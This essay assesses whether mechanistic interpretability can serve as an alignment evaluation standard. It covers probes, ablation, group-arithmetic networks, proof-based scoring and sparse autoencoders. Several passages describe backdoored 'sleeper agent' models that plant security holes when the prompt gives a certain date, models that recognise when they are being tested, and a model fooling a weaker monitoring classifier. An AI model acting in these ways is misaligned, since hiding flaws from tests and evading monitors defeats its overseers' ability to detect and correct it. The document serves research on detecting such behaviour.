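# Mechanistic interpretability between science and engineering, and its prospects as an alignment evaluation standard

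## What interpretability methods do and what an evaluation standard needs

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. The field is needed because developers design a training procedure that adjusts billions of numerical weights, and the resulting network can write working code without anyone being able to say what steps it follows. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives the field both scientific and engineering goals. It defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely.

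Before a new model is released, a company or regulator needs to decide whether it is misaligned, that is, whether it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Prediction can be possible without control, or the reverse, and neither is quite what this decision requires. How far interpretability can support the decision depends on what its methods measure.

### Activations, features and circuits

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next one. The model is a stack of layers, and at each layer it computes an activation for every token, which is a list of often several thousand numbers. Attention heads copy information from one token's list to another's. Multi-layer perceptrons, whose units are the network's "neurons", transform the information at a single token. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues,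 2026) describes the activation at any layer as the encoded input plus everything earlier components added to it. Because these contributions are summed, researchers can study what a single component added.

A typical neuron responds to several unrelated things, a property researchers call polysemanticity. They therefore look for features, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) formally defines as directions in the space of activations, each matching some interpretable property.

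The usual explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, in which the network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. For example, suppose an activation has two numbers but must represent three features. Training could assign them the directions (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2), which lie 120 degrees apart. When only the feature at (1, 0) is present, the dot product of the activation with each direction is 1 for that feature and −½ for the other two, and a later layer that sets negative values to zero leaves only the feature that is present. When two features are present together, each gives ½ instead of 1, so the scheme relies on features seldom occurring together. The first of the two numbers changes with all three features, as the activation of a polysemantic neuron does. For large models superposition remains a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues point out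 that polysemantic neurons can also arise when there are enough dimensions for every feature.

A circuit is a set of connected model components or features said to carry out a particular behaviour. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. When asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers Austin. It might have memorised the sentence, or it might first work out that the state is Texas. To find out, the researchers built a replacement model that approximates Haiku using 30 million features that are easier to interpret, and mapped how those features influenced each other. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote the answer Austin. The model also used some shortcut reasoning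 in parallel.

The map describes the replacement model, so it was only a hypothesis about Haiku until the team tested it there. Suppressing the Dallas features made Haiku name other state capitals. Suppressing the features for saying a capital made it give completions that were not capitals. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features they had found with a parallel prompt about Oakland, the model answered Sacramento. This result is good evidence for the Texas step, but the example is a success picked from many attempts. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

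### What each method can show

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka sort the field's methods by whether the researcher only observes the network or also alters it. This determines whether a finding is about correlation or causation.

A probe is a small classifier trained to tell apart a model's activations on examples with and without some property. It is usually linear, computing a score *w·h + b* from the activation *h*. High accuracy shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not that the model uses it. The classifier may also have learned to detect something that merely accompanies the property. One safeguard is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much worse it does. Probes give only correlational evidence. Barez and colleagues endorse them for triage and early detection, but list judging a model's safety or alignment from probing results as an inappropriate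 use.

Steering intervenes on a network by changing its activations as it runs. Researchers commonly average the activations on prompts that the model refuses, subtract the average on prompts it answers, and add a multiple of the difference, called the steering vector, to the model's activations. If the model then refuses more often, the vector's direction has a causal influence on refusal. This does not show how the model normally arrives at a refusal, because adding the vector may change several features at once or work through a pathway that normal inputs never engage.

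In ablation, the researcher replaces a component's activations with reference values, such as zero or their average, and measures how much the model's performance drops. A large drop is causal evidence that the behaviour depends on the component. A small drop is harder to interpret, because networks often contain redundant pathways that produce the same output when one fails.

Activation patching takes the replacement values from a run on a different input. If *M* is a score for the model's output, such as its preference for the right answer over a wrong one, the effect of a component *S* on input *x* is

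*s(S, x) = M(normal run on x) − M(run on x with S replaced)*.

This too is causal evidence, and it allows a stricter test, in which a researcher replaces everything outside a proposed circuit and checks whether the behaviour survives. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at the same time, and typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the behaviour. That may be a good result for a scientist, but someone looking for a hidden aim could miss it in the unexplained 20 to 40 per cent.

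### Explanations, tools and verdicts

Interpretability research produces explanations, tools and verdicts, which people often judge by the same standard. An explanation is a claim about how a network computes something, and its test is faithfulness, or how closely it matches the computation the model performs. A tool performs a task, such as flagging dangerous prompts, and its performance is measured. Nobody needs to understand why it works, provided that it outperforms alternatives that need fewer resources. A verdict is a conclusion about a particular model that someone uses to decide whether to release, retrain or withhold it. It has to be right about that model, and the person deciding needs to know how often such conclusions are wrong.

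An early experiment on deception shows how much the three can differ. Researchers at Anthropic had built "sleeper agents", models trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Models like these, deliberately trained to have a known flaw so that researchers can score detection methods on them, are called model organisms. In April 2024 Anthropic published a simple probe for detecting the sleeper agents. The researchers recorded the model's activations after the question "Are you a helpful AI?" was answered "no" and after it was answered "yes", and used the difference as their detector. They then measured how far the model's activations on each new coding prompt pointed in that direction, before the model had begun its reply.

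The detector worked as a tool for these models, scoring 99.3 per cent on AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen dangerous prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would score 50 per cent.

The result was weak as an explanation. Most of the 1,000 random directions tested did poorly, but the best reached 95.3 per cent. Questions with an obvious factual answer and no connection to danger did better still, at up to 98.7 per cent. The approaching misbehaviour changed the activations in the model's middle layers so much that many directions could detect it. This shows where the information lies, but little about how the network computes the decision or turns it into faulty code.

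The probe could not support a verdict on any other model, as Anthropic acknowledged. The large difference may be a by-product of how the researchers planted the backdoor, and nobody knew whether a model that became deceptive during ordinary training would show anything similar. A safety team that ran the probe on a new model and found nothing would learn very little. The probe correctly found nothing in Claude 2, the base model without a backdoor, but it would also find nothing in a deceptive model whose activations carried the deception in some other form.

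### The limits of testing behaviour

Behavioural evaluation, which judges a model by its outputs, is quick and cheap, can cover a wide range of situations, and remains the default way to assess AI systems. But it samples a finite number of inputs, and a model can produce good outputs on them in very different ways, which is a reason to look inside it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that behave identically, one through sound reasoning and the other through brittle shortcuts. Their scores differ only when the inputs change. Scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to ability, such as test questions leaking into the training data.

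The problem is worse for misalignment, because the difference between test and use may itself trigger the bad behaviour. A sleeper agent whose backdoor depends on the date passes every test dated 2023. Standard safety training did not remove the backdoor, and training on adversarial examples often made the model better at hiding it. Changing the date would have exposed the flaw within minutes, but nothing in the ordinary results suggested trying it. A model with evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognises when it is being tested, does not need a cue as simple as a date. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues formally that where a model's policy can depend on signs of evaluation, a finite set of behavioural tests cannot establish whether the model is aligned. The argument would no longer apply if testers could make tests that no model could tell from real use.

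White-box methods, which use a model's internals as well as its outputs, have access to evidence that behavioural tests lack, but this does not show that they do any better. Their coverage is partial too, so Barez and colleagues want researchers to write that they found no deception circuit among the components they examined, never that none exists. White-box methods also depend on behaviour for validation, since counting a detector's mistakes requires knowing which models misbehave.

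### Requirements for an evaluation standard

An evaluation standard is an agreed test procedure with defined targets, known error rates and a rule for acting on the results. For interpretability to supply one, six things have to be in place:

1. A defined property, precise enough that two competent testers would agree on which models have it.
2. A fixed procedure, with the layers, prompts and thresholds settled before the result is in.
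3. Known rates of misses (flawed models that pass) and false alarms (sound models that fail).
4. Reproducibility by outsiders, who need access to the model's internals to repeat the test.
5. A decision rule that says in advance which result leads to which action.
6. Validity on models unlike those that the developers of the test used to build it.

Deception is hard to define because a false statement is not enough; the model may simply be mistaken. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field lacks examples it can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that the known workarounds are not enough on their own. Without such labels, evaluators cannot count a detector's misses and false alarms.

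Small samples make a method's miss rate even harder to estimate. If a method catches the flaw in ten model organisms out of ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 26 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. That figure also assumes that the ten are a fair sample of the flawed models that matter, which is unlikely because their flaws were planted and may differ from natural ones.

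Error rates also mean little without a decision rule. Suppose a monitor misses 5 per cent of deceptive conversations and flags 1 per cent of honest ones. If 100 conversations in a million are deceptive, it catches 95 of them but also flags 9,999 honest ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. That may be acceptable if a flag leads to a second, slower check, but it would be absurd if a flag meant withdrawing the model. A figure such as 99 per cent AUROC is not enough to judge whether the monitor is fit for either use, because it specifies neither the threshold for flagging nor the proportion of conversations that are deceptive.

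The field has been lax about procedure and reproducibility. Barez and colleagues criticise hand-picked examples, unreported failures and missing baselines. They want researchers to state success criteria first, compare each method with simple alternatives such as random directions, repeat the analysis with different random seeds, and publish unfavourable results too. Comparison with random directions made it possible to judge how impressive the sleeper-agent probe's results were. Lee and colleagues ask that interpretability claims be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and they grade four families of methods on those criteria. No family earns a clear pass on all three. Probes come closest, with a pass on reproducibility and a "maybe" on the others. A more basic obstacle for outsiders who want to check such claims is that many companies offer their models only through an interface that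 hides the activations.

The last requirement, validity on unfamiliar models, is probably the hardest to meet. Lee and colleagues give a toy example from machine translation in which every doctor in the training data is male, every male is a doctor, and a neuron makes the model choose the masculine article in Spanish. Testing on similar data cannot show whether the neuron responds to doctors or to men, because both interpretations predict the same results until a female doctor appears. Similarly, a deception detector built on model organisms may respond to deception or to traces that the researchers left when they planted the flaw, and further tests on models with flaws planted in the same way cannot distinguish between the two.

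## Networks trained on group arithmetic: three successive explanations

The Spanish doctor is a toy example, but researchers met the same difficulty in real networks small enough to test on every possible input. In 2023 and 2024, three teams studied the same kind of network, trained on the same arithmetic task, and explained it in three different ways. They wanted to know what the network computes, not to build a safety tool, and they chose a task that mathematicians understand completely so that any confusion had to come from the network.

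### The task, and the case of addition

A group is a set with a rule for combining any two of its elements to get an element of the set. The rule must be associative, one element (the identity) must leave all others unchanged, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. The hours on a clock form a group under addition. The 120 possible shuffles of five cards also form a group, called S5, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other.

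The network receives two elements of a group, *a* and *b*, and gives a score to every element *c* of the group. Its answer is the *c* with the highest score. It looks up a list of numbers for *a* and another for *b*, and passes both to a single layer of 128 neurons. Each neuron adds its inputs from the two lists and applies ReLU, which outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The scores are weighted sums of the neurons' outputs.

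Addition modulo 7, where counting starts again at 0 after 6, shows how such scores can work. For *a* = 3 and *b* = 5 the sum is 8, so the right answer is *c* = 1. Suppose that the network scores each candidate by

*score(c) = cos(2π(a+b−c)/7) + cos(4π(a+b−c)/7) + cos(6π(a+b−c)/7)*.

For *c* = 1, *a+b−c* is 7 and every angle is a whole number of turns, so each cosine is 1 and the score is 3. For *c* = 2, *a+b−c* is 6, and the cosines are 0.62, −0.22 and −0.90, which add up to −0.5. Every other wrong answer also scores −0.5, because it produces the same three cosines in a different order. The first cosine alone would also pick the right answer, but its lead over the next-highest score would be only 0.38, compared with 3.5 when all three are added.

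A network can store the sines and cosines for *a* and *b* in its lookup tables and combine them through the identity cos(*x+y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. Neel Nanda and colleagues had found these terms in a network trained to add modulo 113. It was still unknown whether this method was specific to addition.

### Matrices or cosets

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) argued that the modular addition algorithm was a special case of a method that uses representations and works for any finite group. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each element of the group so that multiplying the matrices mirrors combining the elements: ρ(*a*)ρ(*b*) = ρ(*ab*). For addition modulo 7, the matrices are rotations. S5, the group of shuffles of five objects, has several representations, including a "standard" one with four-by-four matrices and a "sign" one that is +1 or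 −1 depending on whether a shuffle takes an even or odd number of swaps.

On this account, the network looks up ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*), multiplies them to get ρ(*ab*), and scores each candidate answer *c* by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(*ab*)ρ(*c*⁻¹). The trace is largest when that product is the identity matrix, which happens when *c* = *ab*. For a rotation, the trace is twice the cosine of the angle, so this score is twice the formula for addition.

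The evidence for this explanation looked strong. In a network trained on S5, traces from the standard and sign representations accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variance in the scores. Keeping only that part of the scores reduced the network's loss (its measured error) on test data by 70 per cent, which suggests that the rest was noise. The lookup tables consisted almost entirely of entries from the two representations. Deleting the standard ρ(*ab*) from the neurons' outputs raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, higher than the roughly 4.8 expected from random guessing. Chughtai and colleagues found similar patterns in seven groups and two network architectures, although the representations learned varied between training runs.

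The explanation was weakest on the multiplication step. In the neurons assigned to the standard representation, ρ(*ab*) accounted for only 11.3 per cent of the variance, compared with 76.7 per cent for ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*) taken separately. Neurons that only add and cut off negative values have no obvious way to multiply four-by-four matrices. Chughtai and colleagues worked out this step explicitly only for the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers.

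Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, rebuilt the experiment and looked for the matrix multiplication, but they too found it only for the sign representation. Elsewhere, they saw that a neuron's input from each shuffle took only a few distinct values.

A neuron can help determine whether the card in place 1 ends up in place 5 after two shuffles. The first shuffle gives it an input of 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on whether that card moves to place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The second gives it an input of −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on which of those places supplies the card that ends up in place 5. The inputs sum to zero exactly when the two places match, which means the card ends up in place 5. If the sum is positive, the neuron is active, and its output weights lower the scores of all the shuffles that would move the card from place 1 to place 5. A second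 neuron with the signs reversed does the same when the sum is negative. There are 25 combinations of starting and final place, and together they identify any shuffle. The set of 24 shuffles that move the card in place 1 to place 3, for example, is a coset, and other neurons use other kinds of coset.

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, and found that over 99.2 per cent of the neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, most of them far less. Removing the neurons without this property left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks. The team also tested its account by intervening on the networks. Reversing the sign of one side's input should stop the numbers from cancelling, and accuracy fell to 0 per cent. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent when both signs were reversed, which the account predicts should do no harm. Replacing ReLU with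 the absolute value should help, because one neuron can then do the work of two, and the loss did fall, a result that the matrix account does not predict.

Stander and colleagues could also explain why the earlier evidence had looked so good. Quantities that are constant on cosets tend to concentrate on a few representations, and counting the cosets that *ab* and *c* share gives scores that correlate with the traces. So most of the measurements by Chughtai and colleagues were correct and fitted either account. Stander and colleagues concluded that even in a setting this simple, it is very hard to do interpretability research and be confident in the result. They also wrote that they had "completely" reverse-engineered the network, a claim that has held up less well than their warning.

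### What both explanations missed

The coset account does not specify which numbers the neurons use. Many choices of numbers make the sums cancel in the right cases, but some of them would make a poor network because the sums would also come close to zero in the wrong cases. The account also constrains the output weights only loosely and omits the bias, a constant that the network adds to each score. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) listed these gaps in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* and found structure that fills them.

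The standard matrices of S5 act on four-dimensional space, which has room for five evenly spaced unit vectors, as three-dimensional space has room for the four corners of a tetrahedron. Each matrix moves the five vectors onto one another, just as a shuffle moves five cards. The network devotes at least one neuron to every ordered pair of these vectors, (*u*, *w*), which makes 25 pairs. Up to scale, the neurons together compute

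*score(c) = −Σ (u · ρ(g)w) × max(0, v·u − v·w), with g = a⁻¹cb⁻¹*,

where the sum runs over all pairs and *v* is a fixed vector that the network has learned.

When *c* is right, *g* is the identity and ρ(*g*)*w* is *w*. Pairs with *u* = *w* contribute nothing, because the second factor is zero. For all other pairs *u · w* is −¼, so with the minus sign in front none of them can lower the score. When *c* is wrong, ρ(*g*) maps some *w* to a different vector *u*. The dot product for that pair is then 1, so the pair lowers the score. The right answer therefore gets the highest score, and the network does not need to multiply two matrices.

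It follows that each neuron stays within a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed, and that its inputs are constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had observed. The new account also solves a puzzle left over from 2023, which is why networks learn the standard four-dimensional representation of S5 much more often than the other four-dimensional one. Wu and colleagues point out that the smallest suitable set of vectors has five members for the standard representation and ten for the other, so the network needs 25 neurons for the standard representation and 100 for the other.

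### Scoring an explanation with a proof

Wu and colleagues repeated the coset interventions on a network they knew the coset account could not describe, and the results went in the same direction as before. Interventions of this kind can refute an explanation, but passing them is weak support for it. More causal tests would therefore not have settled whether the third account is better than the first two, and fitting the data does not by itself make it better.

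They turned to a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), which is based on the idea that anyone who understands a network should be able to guarantee its accuracy without checking every input. The researcher writes a program that takes the network's weights and the proposed interpretation and returns a number that is provably no higher than the true accuracy. This must hold even if the interpretation is false, so a bad explanation can only lower the guarantee. A program that always returns 0 per cent is valid and takes almost no computation, while one that runs every input returns the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the network. A good explanation gives a guarantee close to the true accuracy (a tight bound) with less computation than checking every input.

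For the group networks, the program first builds an idealised network that follows the interpretation exactly. It then calculates how far the right answer leads in the idealised network, and the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. It counts an input as correct only if the lead is larger than the possible difference. In the example with addition modulo 7, the lead was 3.5. If the real scores could shift the comparison by at most 1, the answer is certain to be right. If they could shift it by 4, the program can't count that input as correct, even though the network may well answer it correctly.

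The explanation saves computation because the score in the formula above depends on *a*, *b* and *c* only through *g*, so one run of the idealised network covers all 14,400 pairs of shuffles. The table shows the published averages for 100 networks trained on S5 and for 151 small transformers that Gross and colleagues trained to find the largest of four numbers.

| Study | Basis of the proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Cost |
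|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Checking every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Wu and colleagues | Sets of vectors | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Gross and colleagues | Checking every input | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ operations |
| Gross and colleagues | Part of the interpretation | 95.3% | 2²⁵ operations |
| Gross and colleagues | All of the interpretation | 70.2% | 2²¹ operations |

The guarantee averaged 50.4 per cent, but it was close to 100 per cent for roughly half the networks and zero for the rest. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks with a guarantee of zero and found that many did not fit their account. In some, the vector *v* differed from pair to pair, and in others some pairs had no neuron. Among the 55 per cent of networks with neither defect, the average guarantee was 91.7 per cent. A proof based on the coset account guaranteed 0 per cent for every network.

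This is a good example of a metric helping science. All 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier papers described, so the earlier measurements would have passed them all. The proofs failed on half, which showed the researchers that they did not understand these networks. The metric was also hard to satisfy by accident, because an explanation that leaves something out gives a weaker bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a paper on what makes an interpretability explanation good, notes that the method rewards both accuracy and simplicity. Causal interventions do not measure simplicity.

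A low score is harder to interpret than a high one because turning an informal explanation into a program takes judgement. Wu and colleagues wrote the coset program themselves, and they concede that some of its worst-case assumptions may have been harsher than necessary. They also concede that the coset account contains real insight despite its score of zero. The score is best read as a measure of how much of the network's accuracy an explanation can guarantee, which is a narrower question than whether the explanation is true.

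### Beyond small networks

The proofs already ran into problems with the transformers in the table, which have only one layer and no multi-layer perceptrons. An interpretation never matches the weights exactly, and Gross and colleagues had to assume the worst case for any remaining difference they could not explain. When they approximated each of several matrices separately, every error was small, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, which made the guarantee worthless. Such errors can compound further in models with more layers. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors cancel in practice, and they suggested settling for estimates of what typically happens.

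The Alignment Research Center, which funded their project, now works mainly on such estimates. Its paper *Competing with sampling* measures them against ordinary random sampling. Running a network on *N* random inputs and averaging the outputs gives an estimate whose expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by *N*. The centre conjectures that every network has an explanation, not much larger than the network, from which an algorithm could do at least as well in the same computing time. The algorithm must be "mechanistic", which has no formal definition yet but roughly means that its estimates may never rely on untested inputs resembling tested ones. If a network outputs 1 on a hundred random inputs, sampling puts the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would count those hundred outputs but leave its estimate for the other inputs unchanged until the network's structure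 gave a reason to revise it.

The safety case for this rests on rare events. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Observing it by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply them.

The Alignment Research Center does not expect people to be able to read these explanations, which is a large departure from the group papers. It also had to close a loophole, because an "explanation" could score perfectly by just stating the average output. The conjecture now requires good estimates across many randomly chosen contexts, too many for an explanation of limited length to list the answers.

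*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) contains the main published result so far. Wilson Wu, its joint first author, also led the 2024 work on groups. The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates the means, covariances and some higher-order statistics of the activations layer by layer, without running any inputs through the network. For networks with fixed depth, width *n* and polynomial activation functions, the team proved that reaching a small enough squared error ε² takes time proportional to *n*/ε² with this method and *n*²/ε² with sampling. In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

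The Alignment Research Center credits the yardstick for this. Its post *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says that the general approach dates from 2022, but that the researchers found the details that made it accurate only after they set out to beat sampling. The post also acknowledges that the method often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has optimised it for the hardware. More seriously, it works only for networks with random weights, which have not learned anything. Training creates structure that the low-order statistics miss, and the estimator would need information about where that structure is.

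Progress on trained networks has been much slower. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026 during a debate over whether the field should still aim for complete reverse-engineering, offers trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters as test cases. Of the three networks the post examines closely, the centre's researchers fully understood the smallest and did not understand the largest. The random networks in the 2026 experiments had about 330,000 weights, so learned structure is a far greater obstacle than size. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one of the centre's researchers writes that the centre does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding such structure and passing it to an estimator, and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag".

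An estimator that worked on trained models would still need a precisely defined quantity to estimate. For the group networks this was accuracy, whose definition nobody disputes. For catastrophic behaviour, the centre suggests having a second AI system classify the model's outputs, but acknowledges that a model smarter than the classifier could learn to fool it.

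## Sparse autoencoders: what their metrics did and did not measure

The researchers who explained the group networks understood the task completely and could test every input, but nobody has a list of the features in a large language model to check an explanation against. From 2023 the field's most popular way of looking for these features was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few learned features. Researchers could not compare the learned features with the true ones, so they judged SAEs by indirect scores. For much of 2024 they improved those scores without knowing how much the improvement mattered.

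### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE's encoder takes an activation *x* and computes a longer list of numbers,

*z = σ(Ax + a)*,

where *A* and *a* are learned weights and σ sets small or negative values to zero. Researchers call the entries of *z* latents. One widely used SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has about 65,000 latents for activations of 2,304 numbers, and nearly all of them are zero at any given token. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation:

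*x̂ = Bz + b*.

Each latent has its own direction, a column of *B*, so the reconstruction *x̂* adds up the directions of the active latents in proportion to their values. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce

*loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents)*.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the number of active latents, and λ sets how much extra error is acceptable in exchange for one fewer active latent. Some designs instead penalise the sum of the latents' activations, or keep only the *k* largest.

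This loss can favour latents that do not match the true features. In the earlier example of superposition, a network gives three features the directions (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2). Suppose an SAE has one latent for each. When only the first feature is present, one latent rebuilds the activation exactly and the loss is λ. When only the first two are present, the activation is (½, √3/2) and the SAE needs two latents, so the loss is at least 2λ. A fourth latent with the direction (½, √3/2) could rebuild this activation by itself, reducing the loss to λ. If the two features occur together often enough, training will tend to produce that latent. The SAE's error and sparsity will both look better, but its latents will no longer match the three features the network uses. Researchers have seen this flaw in real SAEs and call it feature composition.

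### Loss recovered

A low reconstruction error does not guarantee that an SAE has kept what the model needs, because a small error can fall in an important direction. Researchers therefore also run the model with the reconstruction in place of the activation and measure how much worse it predicts the next token. They usually report

*loss recovered = (L(zeros) − L(SAE)) / (L(zeros) − L(original))*,

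where *L(original)* is the model's normal prediction loss, *L(SAE)* is its loss with the reconstruction, and *L(zeros)* is its loss with zeros in place of the activation. If these are 2.5, 2.7 and 10.5, the SAE recovers 7.8/8, or 97.5 per cent.

Replacing activations with zeros in the middle of a network does so much damage that even a mediocre reconstruction would score well. A loss of 3.3 would still give a score of 90 per cent. The rise from 2.5 to 2.7 means that the model gives the correct next token about 18 per cent less probability on a typical prediction, a noticeable decline. The score also depends on what researchers substitute for the activations. If they use the average activation instead of zeros and the loss rises only to 6.5, the same SAE scores 95 per cent.

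In its first progress update, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team gave its two main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models and studying their basic science. The team spent much of 2024 on this work, developing designs that recovered more loss at a given level of sparsity and releasing a large collection of SAEs called Gemma Scope. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), it looked back on this as a tactical error. A perfect reconstruction would have been a fantastic result but was unrealistic, and nobody could say what a smaller error meant or how small it had to be before an SAE became useful for anything. The scores did show that nothing broke when the method moved to larger models, but the team felt that it had learned little in the first six months about whether SAEs could provide an interpretable version of any activation.

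### A test on unfamiliar prompts

*Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, published by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues in March 2025, tested whether SAEs were useful. The team wanted a task that could be described without mentioning interpretability and on which SAEs should have an advantage. They chose detecting harmful intent in prompts to a nine-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2. An ordinary linear probe reads every number in the activation, so it can learn accidental patterns in the training data. The team predicted that a probe restricted to a few SAE latents would pick out the central concept and therefore cope better with unfamiliar prompts.

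The training set had 4,046 prompts, with harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless ones from another. The team disguised some of the harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. It also made some harmful-looking prompts innocent, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The 3,850 unfamiliar prompts came from other datasets and used different tricks, including two jailbreaks absent from training and innocent requests to repeat a text in capitals or find synonyms for its key words.

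The ordinary probe scored an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe on a single latent could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had expected. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained ordinary probes on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation. This lowered performance by 0.0018 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048, about 27 times as much, on unfamiliar ones. The SAE had discarded information that the probes needed mainly for unfamiliar prompts. Metrics averaged over ordinary text, such as loss recovered, are poor at detecting this kind of omission.

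One task is limited evidence, but a broader study found much the same. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with standard classifiers on 113 datasets, including under conditions that might favour SAEs, such as scarce data, wrong labels and inputs that differed from the training data. The SAE probes did not consistently outperform the standard classifiers under any of these conditions. A post on the same project, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, warned that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for performance on the tasks people care about.

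Researchers dispute what the negative results show about SAEs. Sam Marks, who had earlier used SAEs to remove bias from a classifier, argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce probes that generalise better. On this view, the experiment tested whether classifiers do better when they rely on only a few concepts, which is not a question about SAEs. Smith and colleagues partly agree, suggesting that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, and that an SAE may represent accidental patterns just as well as the real signal. A member of the team replied to Marks that they had changed their minds because of several failed applications and the known flaws of SAEs, and that good uses should not be so hard to find if SAEs were such an advance.

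Marks is right that the experiment cannot show whether the SAEs found the model's concepts, but it does show that they were the wrong tool for an important job. It was also far more informative than another improvement in loss recovered would have been, because the team had made a prediction that could fail. The team later deprioritized SAE research as part of a wider change of strategy.

### Finding things nobody was looking for

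During the same project, SAEs were useful in a way that the probe scores did not reflect. Smith and colleagues looked for the latents that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, and one of the best seemed to respond to question marks. Every harmful prompt was an instruction, and only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The team removed this and other formatting differences before running the comparison. This helped the ordinary probes too, so the final results somewhat understate what the SAEs contributed.

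Unlike a probe, an SAE needs no labelled examples, so it can reveal a property that nobody thought to label. Google DeepMind credits SAEs with several such discoveries, including that language models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and that they sometimes plan ahead without writing the plan down. SAEs have also helped investigators extract a goal that others had hidden in a model. The DeepMind team concludes that SAEs are powerful for unsupervised discovery, but that someone who already knows what to study should build a dataset for it.

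The evidence that SAEs help researchers make discoveries consists of successful cases, and nobody has counted how often researchers searched through latents and found nothing or were misled. The advantage of SAEs over simpler methods is also uncertain. Kantamneni and colleagues used an ordinary probe to find similar faults in datasets, by reading the texts that activated it most strongly. A member of the DeepMind team compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which can suggest hypotheses without revealing any true structure. The same researcher was unsure whether SAEs suggest better hypotheses than methods that need only a model's outputs.

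Marks sees a different use for SAEs, which is fixing a classifier that relies on the wrong feature. Suppose a classifier must identify people's professions from their biographies, but every doctor in its training data is male. Someone who notices the problem may have no data that separates profession from gender. With an SAE, they can read the descriptions of the latents and switch off those related to gender, leaving the rest of the classifier unchanged. Marks and colleagues made this work in 2024. Deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too. Marks accepts that the task was therefore easier than it had seemed, but maintains that the argument still holds where no such shortcut exists.

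### Benchmarks for SAEs

SAE developers want to know quickly whether a design change has helped, and single experiments are slow. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) collected a set of tests for this purpose, which became the standard. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited the six tests in it that measure general quality.

| Test | What it measures | Result of the audit |
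|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Accuracy of a classifier that reads only a few latents | Tracks true quality on synthetic data, but most good SAEs reach the maximum |
| SAE-probes | The same, with 113 datasets instead of 5 | The most reliable of the six |
| Spurious correlation removal | How much of a classifier's bias disappears when the test switches off the latents most associated with it | Better SAEs can score worse |
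| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether switching off the latents for one category harms only the classifier for that category | Scores fall as training proceeds |
| Automated interpretation | Whether a language model can predict from a description when a latent is active | Repeatable, but unable to separate similar SAEs |
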